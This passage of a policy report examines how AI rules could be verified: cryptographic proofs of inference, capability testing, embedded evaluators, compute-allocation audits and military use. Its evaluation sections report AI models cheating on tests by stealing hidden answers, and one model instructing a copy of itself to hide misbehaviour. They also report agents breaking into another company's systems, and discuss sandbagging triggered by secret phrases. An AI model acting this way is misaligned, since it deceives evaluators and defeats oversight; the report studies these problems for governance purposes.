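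Someone also has to confirm that the theorems express the intended guarantees. Help Net Security writes that the system exists in three forms (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that Anthropic does not promise they all match. People have to compare them by hand.

The program that generates the proofs has not been formally verified. An error in it could not make a correct checking program accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights or cause proofs of true claims to fail. Infobae reports that the time it takes to generate a proof could also reveal something about the weights, a risk Anthropic left out of this version. According to Song, the Lean proof of secrecy covers only single requests, whereas the published speed comes from batches of 24. A developer with valuable weights would therefore have reason to wait, even if a regulator were satisfied.

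### Why training is harder to prove

Published zero-knowledge proofs of training have not gone beyond LoRA fine-tuning of models with up to about 13 billion parameters. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. No proof covers the full training of a leading model, so the computation such a proof would require is unknown, but FlashProve's speed allows a rough estimate.

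Llama 4 Maverick uses about 16 billion parameters for each token, with about two operations per parameter. An H100 that proves 110 tokens a second therefore proves about 3.6 × 10^12 operations a second, and would need about 890,000 years to prove a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 could do the training in about a day but would need more than seven months to prove it.

That estimate assumes that proving an operation takes no more computation in training than in inference, which is optimistic. One commitment can cover millions of inference requests, but training changes the weights at every step, and each new version needs its own commitment. At 39 minutes per commitment, one machine would need about nine months just to produce the commitments for 10,000 steps. The proof would also have to cover the backward pass and the optimiser, which use numbers ranging from very large to very small.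 Floating-point formats are designed to handle this range, but integers would need many more digits.

The mismatch between integer and floating-point arithmetic also matters more in training. It changes some of the words in a reply during inference, but during training the differences build up, so an integer copy of the run would end with different weights. The operator therefore could not train as usual and prove an integer version afterwards. It would have to train in arithmetic that the proof system can handle, and accept any loss of speed or quality in its most expensive product.

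Proving only a sample of a training run still takes too much computation. Re-running 300 of a run's 100,000 segments takes 0.3 per cent of the original computation, but proving those segments at FlashProve's speed would take about two-thirds as much computation as the whole run. For now, re-running samples on a trusted cluster is therefore the only practical option for training, and governments that want limits on training still have to agree on such a cluster.

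### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes that an output follows from a given prompt and the weights behind a given fingerprint. The verifier still has to know which model the fingerprint belongs to. Ticong notes that customers need to get the fingerprint from a trusted party, since a dishonest provider could supply the fingerprint of a cheaper model and then produce a valid proof for every reply.

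An outside evaluator could be that party. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how proofs could show that the model in service is the one evaluators tested. The evaluator would record the model's fingerprint during its tests, and anyone could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in service. But this comparison is only as good as the tests, because a model that gives dangerous advice or contains a hidden flaw the evaluators missed still produces valid proofs.

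A proof also does not show how much computation took place. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the operator builds a model with very large but mostly trivial weights. The model's replies follow from the committed weights but take little computation to produce. If a verifier used proofs to account for chip time, the operator could claim that its chips were busy running the hollow model while using them for something else.

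An operator could also falsify the inputs. Customers know what they typed, but a verifier who examines an operator's records has only the operator's word that customers sent those prompts. To cover up a day of secret work, the operator could invent prompts afterwards and prove the replies. Commitments made at the time, or fingerprints from a network tap, would prevent this. Many services also add their own hidden instructions to each prompt. According to Song, FlashProve does not handle hidden prompts, so the provider would have to disclose that text before anyone could check the reply.

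How much a proof covers also depends on the settings. In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof checked only one generated token, and if the provider cuts a reply short, verification accepts it as a complete, shorter reply.

Finally, valid proofs of every declared reply do not rule out undeclared work, so the verifier still needs a complete record of what the cluster did. This matters most when the operator is a state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty ways to govern AI at inference and finds none adequate against a highly capable government that runs the models itself.

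## Testing what a model can do

A cryptographic proof can tie a reply to a particular set of weights, but nobody can yet tell from the weights whether a model could run a cyberattack. To find out, an evaluator has to give the model tasks and see what it does. Success shows that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different prompt, better tools or more time. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do, while checking compliance with a rule that forbids dangerous capabilities requires an upper bound.

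Training computation does not provide that upper bound either. Ansari, drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a training limit. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand an existing model, or spend more computation at inference. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, so that presumption would cover only the first model.

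### How the test conditions change the score

Evaluators connect a model to a test through a program called a harness, which passes on the tasks, carries out the model's actions and controls what the model can remember. The harness can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, OpenAI's leading model, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses memory features OpenAI designed for its models. Both scores were for the same set of games and were published on the same day. A rule that banned any model scoring above 80 per cent would have banned Astra only if it was tested with the second harness.

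The model's reasoning setting also mattered, but only with the standard harness. There, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with reasoning switched off, 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. With the other harness, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting. An evaluator who had tried only low effort with the standard harness would have had little reason to expect a score near 100 per cent.

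OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the difference to memory, based on tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages, without changing the model's weights, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth as much output.

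ARC Prize has good reason to keep its standard harness, since it allows models from different companies to be compared under the same conditions. But a verifier enforcing a limit on capabilities needs the higher score, because customers can use the better settings. Bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and tuning is called elicitation. OpenAI looked for the fault in the harness because it wanted a higher score. A developer that needed to stay below a limit would have no such incentive, so the verifier would have to do the elicitation itself or check the developer's work.

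### When a model cheats

The nonprofit METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need for them. Its usual measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

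The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That is reasonable for a voluntary assessment, but a verifier who distrusted OpenAI could not rely on those scores.

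How to count cheating depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. Stealing the answer to a programming task is poor evidence that a model can write the program, but much better evidence that it can find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system, an ability that a rule on cyberattacks would cover.

### Abilities that appear after the test

A developer or user can make a model more capable after the evaluation, for example by giving it tools. In another ARC-AGI-3 experiment, ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, and the model wrote planning programs and search algorithms for each game. For a maze with guards, it built separate programs for navigation, combat and tracking the patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. An evaluator who tested the model without tools would learn little about what it could do with them.

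Fine-tuning is harder to anticipate, especially when anyone can download the weights. OpenAI warns that determined attackers could fine-tune its open-weight models to bypass their safety refusals, and that the company could not then revoke access or add protections. Before the weights are released, an evaluator would have to fine-tune the model in a similar way and test the result, though an attacker with better data might still achieve more than the evaluator did.

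More computation at inference can also reveal abilities that a short test misses. For an August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", but that bound applies only to the conditions OpenAI tried. A user can also run the model many times and keep the best answer. If an evaluator sees 300 failures in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a user who made 1,000 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Repeated attempts help the user only if a correct answer is easy to recognise, as it is with working computer code.

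Some tests also run out of hard tasks. Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, so the test can hardly measure any further improvement in Astra's successors, at least with that harness. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and narrow goals that do not represent the complexity of the real world. A regulator can still use a saturated test to enforce a limit below the test's ceiling, but not one above it. Harder tasks take time to prepare, so a regulator whose limit depends on them would have to commission them before the models arrive.

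### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately underperform, which would make a dangerous model look safe. An operator subject to a regulatory ceiling on capabilities has a motive to cause such underperformance, and could do so by training the model to fail certain questions unless the prompt contains a secret phrase.

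Evaluators have already observed leading models recognising tests. METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, summarises joint research with OpenAI, which found that awareness of tests and oversight changes how models behave. Sol also tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour, according to incidents that OpenAI shared with METR. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that, during training, Sol began leaving advice for later versions of itself on how to hide errors from users.

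The most useful evidence so far comes from the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. It can show that the model suspects a test or plans to hold back. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught so much of Sol's misbehaviour, and that OpenAI avoids training the model on its chain of thought in ways that would teach it to conceal its intentions. But METR might worry more if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because those models could have learned to evade detection. METR also cannot tell from the incidents that monitors caught how many they missed. Its evaluation focused on capabilities, so its reassurance about concealment rests on a side observation rather than a dedicated test.

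Evaluators can also look for deliberate underperformance by disguising test questions as ordinary work and checking whether the score changes. If they can fine-tune the model, they can train it on a small number of correct solutions. A score that jumps after far fewer examples than a new skill normally needs suggests that the model already had the ability. If the score stays low, the model may lack the ability, or the examples may have been the wrong ones. Neither method can rule out deliberate underperformance.

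### What different kinds of access allow

An evaluator can correct more of these errors if it has more access to the model. When METR evaluated Sol, it sent prompts over the internet to the finished model and to a version without the usual safeguards, and it could read the raw chain of thought. That is generous access for an evaluator that can only query a model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise that went further, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, again with the raw chain of thought.

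| Access | What the evaluator can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | What the model does with prompts and tools the evaluator chooses | Effects of fine-tuning; hidden triggers; whether other models exist |
| Weights and fine-tuning | How much further training improves the model, and whether it restores suppressed abilities | How the company trained the model and uses it internally |
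| Presence inside the company | How the model changed during training, what monitors recorded and what staff know | Anything the company keeps from the evaluator |

Access to the weights also lets researchers study the computation inside the model, which may reveal something its answers do not. But the evaluator can examine only the model the company hands over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and because the risk also depends on the company's controls. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research points out that tests of a finished model could not have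 caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent external auditors or evaluators.

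Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to the pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the withheld information.

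Customer data, legally privileged documents and the model's architecture remain off limits. Without the architecture, METR would find it hard to calculate independently how much computation a training run used.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting company, for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

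OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It covers four organisations with separate tasks:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would be able to detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. A second assessment will examine the monitoring.
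- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help to monitor training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers.

These assessors will see material that outsiders rarely see, such as intermediate versions of models and records from training. But their access is much narrower than Altman's pledge suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though, and it will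 report which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Access to employees has caused the sharpest dispute. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research can speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved. Under its terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain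 how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since no one forced OpenAI to run them, but agrees that they do not meet the commitment. The published terms support his view, although the follow-up that Transluce and OpenAI intend for early 2027 could bring the access closer to what Altman committed to.

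Both companies choose their evaluators, and both schemes are voluntary. A law requiring companies to admit auditors could give a domestic regulator more independent evidence. A rival government would probably want its own inspectors, or at least evaluators it had helped to choose.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Companies update their models often, so a test result can soon be out of date. For each new version, someone must at least decide which tests to repeat. OpenAI reassessed the August update of GPT-5.6 and concluded that it did not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A provider might also switch models without telling anyone, and Ansari lists false claims about which model is running among the threats a regulator has to consider.

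The least demanding check compares outputs. During the test, the evaluator sends the model a set of prompts many times and records how often it gives each answer. Later, the evaluator sends the same prompts to the public service and compares the frequencies. Unlike the token-by-token test that Karvonen and colleagues developed, this check needs neither the weights nor the random seeds.

Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time, and a substitute does so 50 per cent of the time. An evaluator would need about 265 replies to tell them apart with a 5 per cent chance each of a false alarm and a miss. If the substitute answered "yes" 59 per cent of the time, the evaluator would need about 26,000 replies, because the number grows with the inverse square of the difference. One-word replies cost very little, and an evaluator can use many prompts and look for the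 ones where models differ most.

Hidden instructions, a different sampling setting or less precise arithmetic can shift the frequencies even if the weights are unchanged, so the evaluator has to record these conditions and ask the provider to reproduce them. The frequencies can also match when the weights have changed, since a small amount of fine-tuning might add a dangerous skill without affecting the answers to the chosen prompts. A provider that recognised the prompts could also send them to the tested model and everything else to another one. The evaluator can make this harder by keeping its prompts secret, changing them often and sending them through ordinary customer accounts. Cryptographic proofs would identify the weights exactly, but they would take much more computation.

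### Limiting capabilities or limiting computation

A limit on capabilities targets the danger more directly than a limit on training computation, because it can cover a small model that becomes dangerous with good tools and exempt a harmless large model. Amodei wants the law to require that qualified third parties test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate those risks. According to the technology site The Decoder, he also wants a government agency to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risk. An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers stop certain work when tests find dangerous capabilities and resume it only after they meet safety thresholds. Its four versions range from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty to run the tests and pause.

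A limit on computation is easier to verify, because the verifier does not need to question the model or trust its answers. It can also take effect earlier, because an inspector who finds that a run has used half the permitted computation can intervene before the run ends, whereas a capability test needs a model to examine. Testing intermediate versions reduces the delay, but by the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the weights already exist and someone could steal them.

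Either kind of limit can fail to serve its purpose, a risk Baker and colleagues warn of for technical rules in general. With a limit on capabilities, a regulator can allow for this by setting the limit well below the level it considers dangerous. The margin should reflect how much a score can rise with better elicitation. For GPT-5.6 Sol, two settings nearly tripled the score.

Ansari suggests using training computation to decide which models need closer attention. For example, every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP could face capability tests before release and after major updates. This would keep the number of tests manageable, but it would miss a model trained with 10^24 FLOP whose abilities come from computation at inference. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would include that model, but it would also require testing many more, most of them probably harmless.

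## Establishing what computation is used for

Some rules limit what computation may be used for, so a model can pass every capability test and still do work that a rule forbids. A government might cap the share of a company's chips that the company uses to make models more capable, or allow a model to be used in hospitals but not in weapons. Enforcing such a rule requires evidence of the purpose of a computation.

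Purpose is harder to verify than activity because it often makes no difference to the computation. Suppose a company trains ten small models on ten mixtures of data. The runs are safety research if its researchers want to learn which mixtures make a model deceptive, and capability research if they want to learn which make it better at programming. They could also measure both. Power measurements can show that training took place, and re-running the training can confirm the data and the code, but neither can show why the company ran it. Similarly, a hospital and an army can send requests to the same model weights. Evidence of purpose has to come from records about people, such as who started a job and what they did with the result.

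### Logging and sorting every job

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a detailed plan for sorting a company's computation by purpose. Its aim is pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. A company would log and classify every job, publish the share of computation used for each purpose, and let an independent auditor check those figures. It would then move chips away from capability research, mainly to serving customers.

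The log is a database with one entry for each job, which records the job's chip-hours, chip type and time. An entry for a research job also lists the job's owner, code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents the job started. For a customer's request, the company records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether it later trains on the exchange. It also keeps the text, unless the customer's contract forbids it.

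The links to agents matter because agents can start jobs themselves. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in showed that a developer may not know everything its agents do. A company could therefore publish a false account of its computation without knowing it.

AI programs and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also serves safety. They convert chip-hours into H100-equivalents to make different chips comparable, and list idle chips separately, including spares and new racks that have not started work. Their example shows one company's shares without and with pacing:

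| Use of the company's chips | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer exchanges that the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Programs that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The plan limits the sum of the first two rows, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Most of the freed capacity goes to customers, where it can earn the company money. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 per cent, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. They think a year's delay is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking control, and would use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

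The company might publish the share of its computation that goes to each use every two weeks, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects it classes as non-capability, picked at random in proportion to their computation. If a tenth of that computation were really capability research, 30 picks would have a 96 per cent chance of including some of it. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be 26 per cent. Even if a disguised project were picked, readers would have to recognise it from the company's own description.

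Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to have consequences. They would first put the figures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and later move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial reports. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their own companies' records more carefully, even without better auditing.

### Two projects on the boundary

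The published shares mean little unless different reviewers would classify the same job the same way. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would count all of an AI company's work as capability research. They accept a more complicated one so that companies can use their remaining chips for safety research and for outside users. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also treat jobs that use little computation as negligible.

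A company might filter its training data for safety, to remove instructions for making viruses more dangerous. Dean and Larsen, however, list data filtering among their central examples of capability research. The same pass could also remove duplicates and badly written text, which would make the next model better. A filter that removed only the dangerous passages might not improve the model, but an auditor would have to study it to be sure. Under Westover and Sheffield's principle, the job counts as capability research. The company then has to take the chip-hours out of its 20 per cent, so a useful safety measure leaves it less compute for other capability research.

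A model that checks code is harder to classify because its use can change. Suppose a company trains one to spot sabotage in programs written by its own agents. While the checker is used only to monitor the agents, training it looks like safety research. Later, another team uses the checker's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning and gets a better programming model. The new run is clearly capability research, and the original training also counts as capability research under a definition that covers any positive effect on capabilities. The company's earlier disclosures, though honest, are then wrong. An auditor could discover this only by tracing how later jobs use the results of earlier ones, and would then have to revise old classifications.

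According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and a regulator who knows less than the company will find them very difficult to separate. The paper proposes checking whether the company publishes the research instead of what the research is for. The government would reserve a share of each company's chips for safety research, starting at perhaps 5 per cent, and the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that did capability research on those chips would bear the full cost and share the benefits with all its competitors. For example, if it trained the code checker on them, its rivals could use the checker too.

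Auditors could check whether research was published much more easily than they could check its purpose, but requiring publication has drawbacks. Companies might keep their production code out of experiments that they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant. Publication would also give the results to Chinese developers, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks one advantage of slowing American companies is that China would have less to copy.

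### What the audit could miss

Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor has to check that the disclosure is both accurate and complete. Better classification helps only with accuracy.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. They based this figure on reasoning about how such an audit would work, not on results from a real one, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail of the proposal.

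An error of that size would matter more for some rules than for others. If the 6 per cent refers to all the company's computation, a true capability share of 26 per cent could pass as 20. An auditor could still easily tell that from 66 per cent, so the disclosure would be good evidence of a general slowdown. But at a company with a million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days on the assumptions used earlier, so the audit could not enforce a ban on individual runs of that size.

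A company could also have another firm run experiments or generate training data for it, and nothing unusual would appear in the company's own log. Dean and Larsen count outside computation and misclassified research among the evasions that worry them most, partly because both can happen without explicit deception. For example, a team that needs chips may describe its project in the way most likely to win approval. The AI Futures Project suggests companies should agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on exchanges with customers. An auditor would then have to examine where training data came from as well as what the chips computed.

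Some of this is already under way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed compute allocation as one of three public measures and included a snapshot of the company's own figures, which its embedded evaluators are meant to monitor. However, Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work, but Dean and Larsen's plan, published a day earlier, is at least specific enough for a company and an auditor to try.

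In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose shifting resources only if automated AI research passes a threshold for severe risk, and they are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. Their organisation, the Institute for Progress, would redirect talent as well as computation, and a log of chip-hours would not show what a company's researchers had moved on to.

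### Who uses a released model

A rule on research applies to a few companies, but a released model may have millions of users. A provider can check who its customers are, log their requests, and run programs called misuse classifiers that look for signs of harmful use in requests and replies.

Customer checks establish who holds an account. Ansari compares them to financial firms' checks against money laundering. Customer checks suit companies that rent large clusters for long training jobs, because such customers are few and easy to identify. They are less suited to users of a finished model, who send huge numbers of small requests, often through software, and can each spread a task across many accounts.

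Even a rule about who the user is can be hard to comply with. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting access to its model Claude Fable 5 for people abroad and foreign nationals in the United States. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the model went live on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday. Some details of the letter remain secret, but such a rule requires a provider to know its users' nationalities, which payment cards and internet addresses do not reveal.

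Logs contain what a user asked and what the model replied. They are much better evidence of purpose than an account name, but they don't show what the user does with the reply. A question about how a drug affects breathing might come from an anaesthetist or from someone planning a poisoning, and if the user typed nothing else, a verifier cannot tell which from the log.

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so providers rely on classifiers to pick out suspicious ones. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 would raise about 10,000 alarms, of which fewer than 1 per cent would be genuine. That accuracy may be good enough for blocking replies automatically, because an innocent user can rephrase the question, but not for justifying a penalty.

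Ansari's taxonomy of inference-time governance covers twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, fifteen of which have a technical basis in current commercial products. The top rating, "currently deployable", means that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in production, not that a regulator could rely on the complete mechanism. Ansari based the ratings on evidence from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreed with five and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

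These ratings assume a cooperative provider and users of low to medium skill. A domestic regulator could therefore start now with the ordinary customers of large commercial services, as long as it recognizes that skilled users may misuse those services without triggering alarms.

### When the provider cannot see

Some customers have zero data retention contracts, which forbid the provider to keep their data. Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the log would still contain the account, the model and the number of tokens, but no transcript. A classifier could assess the text as it was processed and record the result, but nobody could check that result afterwards. A cryptographic fingerprint would not solve this, because it can only confirm text that is still stored. Requiring providers to keep everything would conflict with customers' privacy, which the law may protect.

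Deleted transcripts also make research harder to audit, because a company could record its own experiments as confidential customer work. An auditor could compare the token counts with invoices and ask the customers to confirm them. The company would then need an outside accomplice, which makes the deception harder but not impossible.

Publishing the weights removes far more evidence, because the developer cannot check who is running their own copy and receives none of their requests. Fine-tuning can also remove the protections inside the model, although Ansari finds that controls outside it can survive. For example, a cloud company that rents out chips may still know who its customer is, even if it cannot tell what the customer's model is doing.

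That outside control also disappears if customers run a model on their own machines. The developer of a closed model can require logging and audits by contract, but the customer controls the software that produces the logs. Ansari's ratings come from major commercial providers, and Ansari treats local hosting as a gap in coverage. Once a model's weights are public, a regulator has no central place to observe what people do with it.

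### Military use

An army can run models on its own machines and keep its logs secret. It may also use the same models as everyone else, so a model's civilian origin is no evidence of civilian use. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

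A developer can restrict military use in its contracts, but it may choose not to. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #166* that Google's contract with the US Department of War allows "all lawful use" and that Google agreed to modify or remove safety barriers on request. Even with a stricter contract, the developer would depend on the military's own account of what it did.

Arms inspectors have used physical measurements to tell permitted weapons from prohibited ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring the neutrons each emitted. Help Net Security points out that AI offers no comparable signal. A civilian and a military model can look the same, and an outside inspector cannot tell from the weights or code whether a model will escalate a conflict or obey an order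 it should refuse.

Tests can provide some warning. In simulated crises, five commercial language models all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. But a military model, like any other, could detect that it was being tested and behave differently in operation. An inspector would also need access to a system the army has strong reasons to keep secret.

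Inspectors need less access to a system when they have a narrower question to answer. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes checking whether AI can control a particular function, such as firing a weapon, without examining the whole system. On a drone, the operating system and other sensitive software could stay closed to inspectors, who would assume that it contains AI. They would examine only the subsystem that fires the weapon and trace where its instructions come from. If an instruction can come from the closed part, they have to assume that AI can fire the weapon. The drone passes if every instruction comes from a human operator through software they can inspect.

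This would support a rule that a human must decide when to use force, but it would not show how the human decides. An officer who approves every target an AI system suggests would satisfy the inspection. The system that selects the targets may not be on the drone.

The result can also go out of date quickly. An army can replace a drone's software with an update, whereas building a banned missile takes a factory. Mittelsteadt suggests taking a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved software so that inspectors can later detect changes. They would need continued access to the drone and would have to approve a new fingerprint after every legitimate update. Alternatively, a permanently attached sensor could monitor the electromagnetic radiation that the drone's electronics emit while running code, and check for deviations from the approved pattern. Mittelsteadt presents both as ideas for engineers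 to investigate. An army in wartime would have strong reasons to refuse either.

Help Net Security suggests starting with a limit on the computing capacity that each country uses to develop military AI. Governments would first have to agree which data centres count as military. The limit would also miss an army that fine-tuned an already trained civilian model, because fine-tuning takes little computation.

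## Small, scattered and shrinking computations

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to get a capable model with little computation. Checks on data centres work only while a dangerous model requires more chips than an operator can hide, and the number needed is falling.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, half the eight-bit speed used in the earlier estimate of five months. At 40 per cent use, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 289 days on 10,000 chips, which is roughly the smallest cluster that can be reliably detected by satellite. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to a third every year, the same result takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years, and 10,000 chips finish in about 11 days. An operator that wants to stay hidden could instead use 370 chips for 289 days.

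### How fast the requirement falls

The threefold rate lies within the published range, which is wide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the improvement at two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, though the researchers had few cases and call the method quite unreliable.

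| Yearly fall in computation needed | Needed after three years | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s for a 289-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 36 days | 1,250 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 11 days | 370 |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 32 hours | 46 |
| Tenfold | 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | 10 |

Algorithmic progress may also be uneven from year to year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, an average of 2.3-fold a year. At the scale of 2023's models, 72 per cent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The next three years could bring another such jump or very little. Gains were smaller at smaller scales, perhaps only 20-fold over the decade for computations of 10^16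 FLOP. But an H100 finishes a computation that small in under a minute, so this does little to reassure a verifier worried about computations of 10^24 FLOP.

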